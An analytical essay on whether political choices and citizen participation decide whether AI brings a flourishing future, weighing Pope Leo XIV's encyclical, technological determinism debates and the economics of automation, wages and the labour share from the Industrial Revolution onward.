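# AI, political choice and the role of citizens in a flourishing future

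## The claim and what would make it true

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work that once needed human thought, such as writing, programming, reading X-rays or sorting job applications. Many writers on AI hold that it will bring a good future only if societies make the right political decisions about it, and that citizens should take part in those decisions. International bodies, economists and the pope have made versions of this claim since 2024. Others, including the founders of an AI company, reject it.

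People use the same words for three claims of very different strength. The marginal reading is that politics changes AI's results only slightly. A law might delay a hospital tool by two years or make a chatbot somewhat safer for children, but the broad course of events would be much the same without it. The distributive reading is that politics determines who gains from AI and which uses are legal, so two countries with identical systems could end up with very different wages, schools and police forces. The decisive reading is that politics determines whether the future is good at all, and that a society that chooses badly ends up poor, unfree or worse, however capable its machines are.

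The marginal reading is hard to deny but justifies rather little. Writers shift between it and the decisive reading, which would justify a great deal but is hard to prove. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an expert survey that grew out of a summit of governments in Britain, concludes that nothing about the future of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task) is inevitable. It then lists what depends on the choices of societies and governments: who develops AI and how, which problems it solves, who benefits, which risks people run and how much money goes into reducing them. Most of that list fits the distributive reading.

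Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), makes a stronger claim about AI, that "choices made by people determine its future." But these choices need not be political. The same report lists developers' technical methods alongside government decisions, and an engineer who tests a model for another month shapes AI's future without any political decision. The United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2025*, subtitled "A matter of choice", is just as broad. It covers the choices people have and can realise in their own lives, as well as those that reshape whole economies.

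### Flourishing, political choice, development and use

In a flourishing future, people in general live well, as measured by freedom, health, security, relationships and a say in common affairs as well as by income. This is close to UNDP's goal for development, that people live lives they value and have reason to value.

The definition slightly biases the answer, because it counts a say in common affairs as one of its measures. A state that gave its people long lives and high incomes but no vote would fall short by definition, whatever the evidence showed. Health, income and security are more informative measures, because whether politics made a difference to them is an open question.

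*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, treats flourishing as something that institutions partly build. Schools shape people's capacity to think for themselves, labour markets shape their dignity and free time, and media shape their attention and ambitions. If that is right, politics does more than share out the benefits machines produce, because laws about schools and jobs are already part of living well. The paper takes this idea from classic sociology (Durkheim, Weber, Foucault) rather than new measurements, though it would be odd to deny it altogether.

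A political choice is a binding decision made for a whole society through its public institutions, whether or not those institutions are democratic. Statutes and decrees in a one-party state both count, but a company's decision to hold back a model and a consumer boycott do not. Voting down an AI bill is also a political choice. Politics can't be left out, because without the bill, the older law of property, contract and patents stays in force, and earlier parliaments and courts made that law.

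Development means making an AI system, such as by training a language model, and use means applying it to a purpose, such as rejecting job applicants. Rules can target either, and people who doubt that anyone can stop development often grant that governments can do something about use. The starkest recent denial of political control over technology is *The future of AI is already written* (2025), by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Even they accept that delaying a powerful technology or regulating its use "may be possible", though they rule out forgoing it entirely.

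### The levers

Governments and organised groups have fairly few tools for changing how a technology affects a society, and all of them predate AI.

| Lever | Everyday example | A possible application to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Petrol stations may not sell leaded petrol | Forbid weapons that choose human targets by themselves |
| Licence | A driver must pass a test before taking a car on the road | Require a permit before a firm sells an AI that prescribes medicine |
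| Liability | The maker of a faulty kettle pays the person it burns | Make a developer pay when a chatbot's advice injures someone |
| Tax | Duty on cigarettes raises their price and brings in revenue | Tax the profits from automation and spend the money on incomes or training |
| Public purchasing | A city buys only low-floor buses, so manufacturers build them | Buy software for schools only if it helps teachers do their work |
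| Labour bargaining | A union and an employer agree on extra pay for night shifts | Agree that managers consult staff before software takes over their tasks |
| Control over where things are built | A council refuses a factory next to a school | Refuse planning permission for a data centre |

These tools act at different points. A tax or a wage agreement can change who gets the money without changing the technology. Bans and licences change what people may build or do, but someone elsewhere may build the thing anyway, a problem that wage agreements mostly avoid. Public purchasing acts earlier than either, by changing what engineers have a financial incentive to design. Labour bargaining is only partly a political choice because the parties are private, but the law determines whether unions may organise and strike.

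### A test for the claim

A useful test of whether a political choice mattered is whether the outcome would have differed under another choice that was open at the time. A choice was open if an institution with the power to make it could realistically have done so. The best sign of that is a comparable society that made the same choice.

The economist Daron Acemoglu used wages in the United States and Sweden as an example in a 2024 lecture at UNESCO in Paris, reproduced in Le Grand Continent's *The Future Of AI Depends On The Choices We Make* (2024). He divided American workers into ten groups, by sex and five levels of education. From 1963 to the mid or late 1970s, real wages rose in all ten. From about 1980 the groups diverged, and for some thirty years the real incomes of people with a high-school education or less fell. Sweden had the same technologies and globalisation, yet its wage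 inequality declined for at least the second half of that period.

So the technology alone did not determine the wage gap. It is harder to say whether political choice did. Sweden sets most pay through agreements between unions and employers' associations, an arrangement that took decades to build and that no American president could have decreed in 1980. President Reagan did have a smaller choice in 1981, when he dismissed striking air traffic controllers he could have kept. Acemoglu thinks other employers followed his example and took a harder stance against unions. But he also thinks the unions' decline was perhaps inevitable, since industry was already shrinking, and that Reagan's decision added to it.

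In most cases of this kind, the alternatives with larger effects are harder to adopt. Swedish institutions would have had a large effect in the United States but were barely an option there, while keeping the controllers was clearly possible but would probably have had a modest effect. Politics did not determine everything in Sweden either, since overall inequality rose even as wage inequality fell, partly because of income from capital. The comparison gives decent support to the distributive reading, at least for wages, but has no bearing on the decisive reading.

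### The fullest recent statement: *Magnifica Humanitas*

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) makes a longer case for steering AI than anyone else of comparable standing. The encyclical, a pope's formal letter of teaching, is dated 15 May 2026, and Leo presented it at the Vatican on 25 May. The Holy See publishes the full text in English and about ten other languages. Leo modelled it on *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 letter responding to the Industrial Revolution.

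Leo's argument starts with the claim that technology is "never neutral", because it takes on the character of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. Religion News Service's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* quotes passages in which he writes that AI tends to strengthen those who already have money, expertise and data, and that small groups can use it to shape what people read and buy and how democracies work. He argues that such power becomes opaque and escapes public oversight.

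Leo XIV accepts private property and free enterprise, but he concludes that patents, algorithms, platforms, infrastructure and data must serve the common good, which in Catholic teaching means the social conditions that allow every person to live with dignity and find fulfilment. He wants those who have more to pay more tax, and he wants the law to define who is responsible at every stage from design to use. He considers an ethical charter written by an AI company insufficient, because a few people would still be deciding the morality of a system that affects everyone.

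Pope Leo's slogan is that AI must be "disarmed". According to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI amid increased reliance*, he told his audience that he chose such a strong word deliberately, to attract attention. Disarming AI means freeing it from a mentality of armed competition, in business as much as in war. Leo says this "does not mean renouncing technology", though he defends slower adoption at times. He also calls for broad participation in programming and regulating AI and in sharing its benefits.

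In the encyclical, Leo moves too quickly from "never neutral" to "the rules must change". Regulators are only one of the four groups he names, and they might have much less influence on a technology than its designers and investors. A technology could also have a bias that nobody can remove. A determinist can agree that AI favours the rich and conclude that it will continue to do so whatever parliaments decide. Leo also needs the premise that different rules would produce different results, which is a question for history and economics more than for theology.

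He mostly holds the distributive reading. He sometimes comes close to the decisive one, as when he contrasts the building of Babel with the rebuilding of Jerusalem. But he says that contest begins "within each one of us", so good laws alone would not be enough for him.

Pope Leo also has a particular idea of flourishing, and people can agree that politics decides AI's results while wanting opposite results. *Address by Anna Rowlands* (Rowlands, 2026), the Durham theologian's speech at the launch, presents his encyclical as an answer to what a flourishing human being is in a time of AI. Part of Leo's answer is that people often flourish through their limitations. *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (Stanton, 2026) reported on 27 November that his message for Lent 2027 will draw on the encyclical and ask people to accept their limits instead of dreaming that humanity can remake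 itself at will. Barnett and colleagues hope for nearly the reverse, with automation that lengthens lives, ends chronic pain and lets people redesign their own moods and minds.

Acemoglu welcomed the letter but thought it too timid. In Social Europe's *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, he objects that Leo never asks what AI should be designed to do, and so does not challenge the industry's aim of imitating and replacing human workers. The political choices he proposes include antitrust action against dominant platforms, public investment in AI that complements human skills, regulation of surveillance and autonomous weapons, and rights for workers and citizens over their data. Many of these would affect how AI is developed as well as how it is used.

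Support also came from Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who said at the launch that AI laboratories work under commercial and geopolitical pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. His testimony is useful because it concerns his own industry, but he asked for critics and moral voices as well as governments, and critics cannot make binding rules. By August, *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* (McLellan, 2026) was reporting new endorsements from technology and politics, which are evidence of the letter's reach but not that its claims are true.

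*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a secular argument for something close to the decisive reading. Using climate change as its example, the paper argues that the necessary technologies exist and renewable energy is cheaper than fossil fuel, so the remaining barriers are vested interests, misinformation and economic structures, which more intelligent AI would not remove. The example is less one-sided than the paper suggests. Cheap solar panels have spread even where climate politics stalled, although public subsidies had helped make them cheap.

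### Who denies it, and what the claim needs

Three groups oppose the claim. Determinists, such as Barnett and colleagues, think that physics and economic incentives have already fixed the course of technology. Believers in markets expect productivity gains to reach workers without political help. Others think that rivalry between firms or nations leaves no real choice. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize founders, Drago argues against the determinists that societies can still favour some technologies over others.

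Each of these groups attacks a different part of the claim, which in full depends on six premises:

1. Technology does not fix its own effects. If social results followed from the machine alone, no vote could alter them.
2. The gains do not spread by themselves. If markets carried them to everybody, governments could stand aside and people would prosper anyway.
3. Restrictions can hold. A restriction is any rule that forbids, limits or sets conditions on a technology, and it achieves little if firms evade it or rival countries exploit it.
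4. Citizens can move institutions, even against well-funded opposition.
5. Citizens should be the ones to decide, in preference to experts, officials or companies.
6. Citizens will keep the power to decide, including in a world where states and employers need their labour less.

The fifth premise is a value judgement, so evidence about wages or treaties cannot establish it. The other premises are matters of fact. Parts of the claim could hold even if others failed. Taxes and wage bargaining could still determine who gains from AI if restrictions on development always failed. Even if markets did spread the gains, a society would have to decide whether the police may use AI to watch everyone.

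"Politics decides" and "citizens should decide" are separate claims. The first three premises support the claim that politics decides, which an authoritarian government could make true by licensing every AI system in the country without consulting anyone. The claim that citizens should decide has its own literature. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), for instance, looks for principled methods of making democratic decisions about the development and use of AI, to reduce unilateral decisions by those who now control it. Someone could share that aim because they believe people are entitled to a say in whatever governs their lives, even if they think politics changes AI's results only at the margin.

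## Does technology fix its own social effects?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely determines how society changes. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss each other's work. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended determinism, treating it as a family of claims that differ on how independently technology develops and how strongly it shapes society. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites him for a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, technology follows its own logic and determines social change. In the weak version, society also influences technology, but technical momentum matters more.

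People who argue about AI often run together three determinist claims:

- Invention: people will invent certain technologies in a certain order, whatever they decide.
- Adoption: once a useful technology exists, every society will take it up.
- Effects: a technology will do much the same thing to every society that takes it up.

Most of the evidence for determinism concerns invention, while most political decisions about AI concern adoption and effects. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a new technology opens a door and that people decide whether to go through it. On this view, making a technology and using it are separate choices, so people could still have a choice about using it even if they had none about making it.

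### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

The classic argument for a fixed order of inventions starts from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. In *Do Machines Make History?*, Heilbroner (1967) split this into the questions of whether inventions come in a necessary order and whether a given technology brings a given kind of society with it.

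Heilbroner, an economist, thought inventions come in order, and he offered three pieces of evidence. Inventors often invent the same thing at the same time, which suggests they are working along a common frontier. Technology makes no great leaps, so nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. He also thought many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead.

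He then gave two reasons why there should be an order at all. First, the knowledge needed to build things accumulates slowly. Second, people need the skill to manufacture them. Hero of Alexandria made a small steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one needs large, accurately made iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder. Other industries must also be able to supply the parts, which requires specialised firms and a large stock of capital.

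Heilbroner called this a plausible case and said he knew of no empirical studies of the question. The evidence from prediction is the weakest part, and he himself cited a catalogue of embarrassing forecasts. The argument from prerequisites is much stronger, but it shows only that some technologies can't appear before others. Steam power requires accurate metalworking, but it doesn't follow that a society with accurate metalworking must have steam power.

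His own examples count against determinism about adoption. Manufacturers in France, and then independently in England, introduced interchangeable parts, which let workers assemble a product without filing each piece to fit. The method did not spread in either country because there was too little interest from the government or the market. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions.

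Heilbroner thought that technology partly determines its social effects. He argued that it strongly shapes work, since a factory needs people who arrive at fixed hours and managers who coordinate them, whoever owns it. But the Soviet Union had much the same technical base as old-fashioned capitalism and called itself socialist. He concluded that nobody could say whether computers would bring "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar", though they would certainly bring technicians and bureaucrats. So the sequence of inventions could be fixed while the most important political facts about a society, such as who owns the factories and whether people can vote out the government, remained open.

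Heilbroner also used history to explain why technology feels like an outside force. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, markets spread new machines without anyone directing the process, and a belief in leaving markets alone discouraged governments from softening the disruption. If he was right, some of technology's apparent independence came from a political choice not to intervene.

### Roads and reactors

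A machine's design can also favour one political order over another. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) describes two ways this happens. Some technologies can be designed in different ways, and the design chosen settles a question of power. A road network, for example, can connect a poor district to jobs or cut it off from them, and once the roads are built the choice may last for generations. Other technologies require or strongly favour a particular political order. Nuclear power needs industrial, scientific and military elites to provide and guard it, so a country that wants reactors has to accept those elites as well.

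AI has features of both, though its development currently looks more like the reactor. According to Jedlička, seven large American technology companies and a handful of other corporations control the leading research, with support from banks, investors and government agencies. But it is unclear how much of this concentration the technology requires. Drago wants engineers to work on open-source models, cheap systems that small groups can run on their own machines, and training methods that spread the computing over many sites. If these become competitive, they will show that the concentration was partly a result of where money was invested.

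The use of AI is much more like the road in its flexibility. Face recognition can unlock a phone or help the police follow a dissident, and a hospital and a secret service could run copies of the same language model. Political choices can therefore do much to shape how AI is used, even if they have little influence over who can afford to develop the largest models. This flexibility may be temporary, because a government that has built its welfare offices or police stations around one system will find it expensive to replace or abandon it.

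### Inventions that arrive twice

Barnett and colleagues are much stricter determinists than Heilbroner. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. Barriers can delay the water but not keep it from the valley floor. Their argument has four premises: inventions appear soon after they become possible, isolated civilisations converge, nobody manages to forgo a technology with unique advantages, and full automation is such a technology.

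They have good examples to support the premise about inventions. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Barnett and colleagues add a recent case. They estimate that the computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 became available only around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

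These cases show that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had given up, people would still have had telephones, and an engineer who refuses to work on AI today probably won't prevent much either. But these inventors all lived in industrial countries that shared a body of science and offered large rewards for success. Changing the rewards would have affected all of them, so we can't infer much from Hall's replaceability about what would have happened if governments had made aluminium unprofitable.

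The sample is also skewed, since a list of things that people invented twice leaves out whatever they invented late or never. Drago mentions a Greek mechanical computer from the second century BC that tracked the heavens, and says that nobody built anything similarly complex until at least the fourteenth century. The Romans had an extremely durable concrete, but their successors lost the recipe for nearly two thousand years.

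Drago also gives a different account of AI's history. Google published its research paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although he thinks this was not the most profitable choice. OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors did not expect a return. Drago infers that such choices brought general AI decades closer. "Decades" is a guess, but by the time of the two-year gap before GPT-4, rich organisations had already decided to pursue AI intensively.

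Clancy's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* gives a more general reason for doubt. New technologies are often combinations of old ones, so there are probably an enormous number of possible technologies, which inventors have explored rather haphazardly. Of those they find, a few get an early lead, often by luck, and pull further ahead because success attracts success. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that where you end up depends on where you started.

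### The Aztecs and the wheel

Barnett and colleagues' main example of convergence is how similar the Spanish and the Aztecs were when they met in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separate development. By their account, both peoples had irrigation, terraced fields, street grids, currency, the concept of zero, tax officials, hereditary nobles and professional armies. They compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately and have nearly the same parts. They conclude that the problems societies face often have only one efficient solution.

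Drago replies with the example of the wheel. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but had no carts, even though the Maya built raised limestone causeways, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals. Drago objects that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. His evidence that llamas can pull carts is a picture, which doesn't show that carts would have been worthwhile in the Andes.

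The Aztecs had the idea of the wheel but did not put it to work, which makes it a good counterexample to determinism about adoption but a poor example of choice. Drago cites no evidence that they debated using carts and rejected them, and if they went without carts because they lacked draft animals, the cause was geography. Critics of determinism often move too quickly from showing that things turned out differently to concluding that people could have decided differently, and the case for politics depends on the second claim.

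A determinist might also answer that the Aztecs are too remote to teach us anything about modern industry. Maas, a researcher on AI governance, examines this answer in *No True Scotland*. The title adapts the fallacy in which someone claims that no Scotsman does a certain thing, then meets one who does and says he is no true Scotsman. A determinist makes the same mistake if he dismisses every society that took an unusual path as not a true technological civilisation.

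Maas considers five ways to define a true civilisation and finds fault with each. If the definition requires roads, armies and stone monuments, it is circular to say that all civilisations converged on roads and armies. Judging societies by their lasting art favours those that used durable materials. In the second century, Kushan builders put up wooden towers at least 400 feet tall in what is now Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them to nothing. A test based on people's welfare would exclude oppressive societies that had important technologies, and a test based on resilience would exclude some well-equipped states that fell to rivals without their technology. The last criterion is how much a society contributed to the Industrial Revolution, but historians disagree about what caused it. If cheap coal was decisive, mining technology is what matters, but if the cause was a culture of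 improvement, earlier inventions matter less.

Maas concludes that we should admit evidence from all kinds of societies and weigh each case. That is sensible, but most of the disagreement is about how to weigh them. He accepts that recent societies can teach us more because they resemble ours. Heilbroner went further in a later chapter that Maas quotes, writing that technical change before capitalism looks more contingent because no "economic force field" guided it. AI companies are under very strong economic pressure of that kind. The missing carts show that an invention doesn't force its own adoption, but they are weak evidence that companies under heavy competition would hold back.

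### Technologies too useful to refuse

Barnett and colleagues make a narrower claim about restrictions. They accept that societies can limit a technology that has good substitutes, which is how they explain the limits on nuclear power. But they think prevention fails when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to stop them. Smugglers took British machine designs abroad in the early nineteenth century, when exporting industrial machinery was illegal. The United States classified strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, and its restrictions collapsed within five years. Competition would explain the pattern, since a state without a decisive technology may lose to one that has it. Dafoe built his defence of determinism on this mechanism.

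The printing press, one of their cases, is weaker evidence than they suggest. Protestantism grew even though Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers, but Spain and Italy also had the press and remained Catholic. The press spread almost everywhere in Europe, while its religious effects varied by country.

Drago's main objection is that the theory cannot be refuted. If a society forgoes a technology, the determinist can say that the technology's advantages were not decisive after all. The objection is fair for the historical cases, where Barnett and colleagues judge the advantage after the event. They could answer it by naming decisive technologies in advance and saying how long a refusal must last to count against the theory. They have named AI but given no date. They set human cloning aside because it has been feasible for only about one generation and might take decades or centuries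 to bring a competitive advantage, so people alive today may never see the test.

His own example of successful steering is renewable energy, which public subsidies supported until manufacturers had learned to make it cheaply. This weakens the premise, because Barnett and colleagues treat the existence of a substitute as a given, and here public money helped to create one. It doesn't show that societies can do without something very useful, since they still burn coal and oil.

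### Full automation

The last premise is that AI will eventually do all human work. Barnett and colleagues use room cleaning as an example. A cleaner with a better vacuum or a robotic arm still has to be in every room, but if a robot can do the whole job, a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without any workers. They expect the same to be true of virtually every job, and they expect any country that refuses AI to fall far behind.

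Drago thinks that AI which helps workers could stay competitive for a long time. Such tools have many individual customers, so their makers get feedback quickly and can improve them faster. He also hopes for very capable systems with narrow purposes, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He admits he can't guarantee any of this. One of his arguments has weakened since 2025, when he quoted an expert who called AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, "slop". By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

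So the technical part of the premise looks stronger than it did when Drago replied to it. But full automation would still leave open who owns the robots and what everyone else lives on. In another post, which Drago quotes, the Mechanize founders predict that most people will share in the wealth. They say the clearest evidence is that governments already redistribute income on a massive scale. Taxes and welfare programmes are political choices, so even these determinists rely on politics to explain why the result will be good.

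Some people who fear AI make a similar mistake in the other direction. Jedlička criticises scenarios in which humans gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI systems take over more tasks. He says they show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although conflict would probably change the path. He points out that people respond to what they expect as well as to what happens. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A widespread belief that AI will make most people powerless could likewise lead to strikes and new laws long before that happened, or it could lead people to give up.

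### Do the differences disappear in the long run?

The determinist's best reply is that these differences don't last. Mexico City is full of cars today, states have spread over almost the whole world, and engineers have worked out how to make Roman concrete. Drago anticipates this reply and answers that copying a technology is different from inventing it. He is right, but his answer is weaker than he thinks, because wheeled transport came to Mexico with the Spanish conquest, and conquest is one way competition removes societies that do without a useful technology.

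Clancy takes a middle position. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life and letting it run again, and Clancy asks what would happen if we did the same with technology. He suspects the major technological paradigms would eventually reappear, because nature has the same regularities everywhere and people can probably discover them by many routes. But he thinks we can have a big effect on the timing, sequence and details.

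The two sides often look at different lengths of time. *Dilemmas of Determinism* says that a generation ago philosophers of technology were among the keenest determinists, while historians of technology attacked the idea. It links the disagreement partly to the scale on which each group worked. Dafoe makes the same point. If you follow one factory for ten years, you see managers, engineers and unions making decisions. If you compare 1500 with 2000, the decisions are too small to see and the growth of technology looks almost automatic. Both descriptions can be accurate, but laws and elections operate over years and decades.

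If a country delayed the automation of office work by thirty years, the delay would be a minor detail in a history of the millennium, but it would last the rest of a 35-year-old clerk's working life. Acemoglu describes a fall in real incomes among less educated Americans that also lasted about thirty years. A later recovery would be little comfort to those who had already retired.

A delay can do just as much harm. If automation lengthens the lives of billions of people, as Barnett and colleagues hope, someone who dies ten years into a thirty-year delay will get none of that extra life. This is a serious argument for speed, but it fits poorly with their picture of a stream bound for the valley floor. If only the destination mattered, there would be no reason to hurry. By urging people to accelerate the inevitable, they accept that the choices left to us could determine whether billions of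 people live longer.

Timing might also change the long-run outcome. Drago argues that companies have a strong reason to build tools for workers while ordinary people have money to spend. If automation comes first and ordinary people lose their incomes, the market for such tools could disappear, and the tools might never catch up. This is speculative, but it is the kind of path dependence Clancy describes. It also means that delaying automation is worth much more if someone uses the time to build those tools.

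## Do AI's gains reach people without political decisions?

Output in the advanced economies has grown about twenty-fold since the Industrial Revolution, and wages have grown with it. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) attributes the wage growth to the scarcity of labour. Machines and knowledge multiplied while the number of workers grew slowly, so each worker's contribution became more valuable. Governments did not have to order wage rises, because firms with better machines wanted more people to run them and had to outbid each other for staff. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects AI to have the same effect, and *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) quotes his claim that the boost to productivity "drives wages *up*, not down".

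People can also gain as customers. Mobile phones began as a luxury but soon became cheap and spread across sub-Saharan Africa without help from charities. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses this example to suggest how AI's products might spread. He thinks AI could do the next 50 to 100 years of biological research in 5 to 10 years, which might eliminate most cancers and double the human lifespan. Medicine is the optimists' strongest example, because a cure helps patients even if their position at work is weak.

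Barnett and colleagues expect even larger gains. They argue that automating the industries behind innovation would speed up invention itself, and that the benefits of automating every job would far exceed the costs. People could gain even if their share of output shrank. If output grew tenfold, a family whose share halved would still have five times as much as before. But the family must have a share, and even the Mechanize founders count on governments to redistribute income to people who rely on wages if the economy is fully automated.

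Amodei also relies on markets less than the phone example suggests. He calls growth of 20% a year in poor countries a dream scenario and "not what happens by default". Top-down campaigns eradicated smallpox, and he thinks bringing perhaps half of AI's health benefits to the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years would take philanthropy and political advocacy. Markets suit phones because the person who pays for one also gets the benefit. They work much worse for vaccines, because some people can't afford them and it is hard to charge for the protection that a vaccinated person gives to neighbours.

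### Why higher productivity may not raise pay

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and fellow economist Simon Johnson argue against the "productivity bandwagon", their term for the belief that rising productivity automatically raises wages. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI, summarizes their alternative view that wages rise only if a technology increases workers' marginal productivity and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain.

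Marginal productivity is what one more worker adds to output. Average productivity is output divided by the number of workers, and it can rise even if marginal productivity doesn't. In a lecture printed in Le Grand Continent, Acemoglu explains the difference with a joke about a factory of the future staffed by one man and his dog. The man feeds the dog, and the dog stops him from touching the machines. If the machines improve and output doubles, average productivity doubles too, but the owner has no reason to hire a second man.

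To illustrate the second condition, Acemoglu uses medieval windmills, which made some tasks ten or more times as productive. Landowners monopolised the mills and sometimes forced peasants to use them, so the peasants gained little. Later the cotton gin, a machine for cleaning cotton, made the American South the world's largest cotton exporter, while conditions got worse for most of the enslaved people who grew the crop. These are extreme cases, because an office worker can resign and a serf or slave could not. Competition between employers then gives office workers some of the bargaining power that a union would. The examples show that institutions can stop gains from reaching workers, but not that free workers always need political help.

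Acemoglu worked out the first condition with the economist Pascual Restrepo, in a model that treats production as a list of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. Suppose an insurer buys software that reads claims. The model separates three effects:

- Displacement: the clerks who used to read the claims lose that work.
- Productivity: claims cost less to process, so the insurer may cut its prices, win customers and hire people for the tasks it hasn't automated. Its customers also have more money to spend elsewhere.
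- New tasks: work appears that did not exist before and that people do better than machines. At Henry Ford's River Rouge plant, machines took over some production work, but the company also needed an army of people for repairs, maintenance, engineering and accounts.

The other two effects may not outweigh displacement. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, point out that the productivity effect depends partly on how many more customers a lower price attracts. Some automation is what Acemoglu calls "so-so". A bad self-checkout till, for example, saves the shop a little in wages without making it much more productive, so it displaces cashiers and creates hardly any demand for other workers. *Agent Manufacturing* (2026) cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that automation tends to hit tasks that paid people more than they could earn elsewhere. These workers are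 likely to take a pay cut even if they find another job quickly.

The effects also change the labour share, the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. Displacement lowers it and new tasks raise it. Here is a simple economy with a fixed number of workers, before and after automation:

| | Output | Labour share | Total pay | Income of owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
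| After, with strong displacement | 120 | 50% | 60 | 60 |
| After, with weaker displacement | 120 | 55% | 66 | 54 |
| After, with enough new tasks | 120 | 60% | 72 | 48 |

Total pay is output multiplied by the labour share. With strong displacement, output rises from 100 to 120 and the labour share falls from 60% to 50%, so pay stays at 60 and the owners get the whole gain of 20. With weaker displacement, pay rises by 10% even though the labour share falls. If these figures measure real output, they already include the effect of cheaper goods, so workers can't count lower prices as an extra benefit.

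A falling labour share therefore doesn't prove that workers are getting poorer. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that it has usually helped them. They estimate that a 1% fall in the US labour share raises average wages by 2.4%, because output grows by more than enough to offset workers' smaller share of it. They attribute about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share.

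I would not put much weight on the size of that estimate.

The formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so measuring capital in cents instead of dollars would generally change the answer. Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets. They accept that wages would fall if the labour share dropped because firms had gained market power, and that average wages can rise while some sectors lose. The basic point still holds despite these problems, because it depends only on the arithmetic in the table.

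### Cotton, wages and the historians

Britain's cotton industry mechanised twice, with opposite results for workers. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work, and by about 1795 it took 300. Spinners lost work, but the cheap yarn increased demand for weavers. From about 1780 to 1800, handloom weaving paid so well that many former spinners took it up, and workers shared in the gains without a law requiring it.

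Then factories began to mechanise weaving. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, handloom weavers' weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, and its real value more than halved. Few could move to the new factories, which employed about 11,000 weavers in 1820, compared with 240,000 handloom weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson blame automation without enough new tasks for workers, and workers' lack of power. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively.

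Their own figures suggest that machines caused only part of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, by which time most of the fall had already happened. The number of handloom weavers had more than doubled since 1788, in a trade that was easy to learn and cheap to enter, so overcrowding probably explains some of the fall. It is also hard to see how a union could have protected hand weaving for long, since by the mid-1820s a power loom was up to seven and a half times as fast. Taxes and relief payments could not have saved the trade either, though they could have shared out the loss.

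Historians agree on how the weavers fared, but not on how other workers did. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. He named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. In Allen's figures, labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, then recovered by 1900.

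Other estimates of real earnings growth between 1780 and 1840 are much higher, at 35% for Humphries and Weisdorf and 46.5% for Clark. Allen finds Clark's wage series unconvincing. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, keeps Allen's earnings figures but uses newer data on output. He finds that between 1770 and 1820, output per worker grew by 15.9% and real earnings by 11.6%. On these numbers, slow productivity growth was the main reason pay grew slowly.

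Crafts also adjusts wages for prices in two ways. Workers' purchasing power depends on the cost of food and rent, but labour's share of income depends on the prices of everything the country produces, including cotton cloth for export, which was rapidly getting cheaper. With the second adjustment, the labour share hardly fell, and was about 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860. Profits grew at the expense of landowners' rents. Workers' purchasing power still lagged behind output after 1820, but by much less than Allen's figures imply.

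Why wages later recovered matters even more for the political claim. Acemoglu and Johnson credit new tasks in railways and heavy industry, along with wider voting rights and stronger unions. Allen explains the recovery without politics. In his model, high profits paid for investment, and wages rose in line with productivity once the stock of capital had caught up with the new technology. If he is right, the gains did reach workers through the market, but many workers died before that happened.

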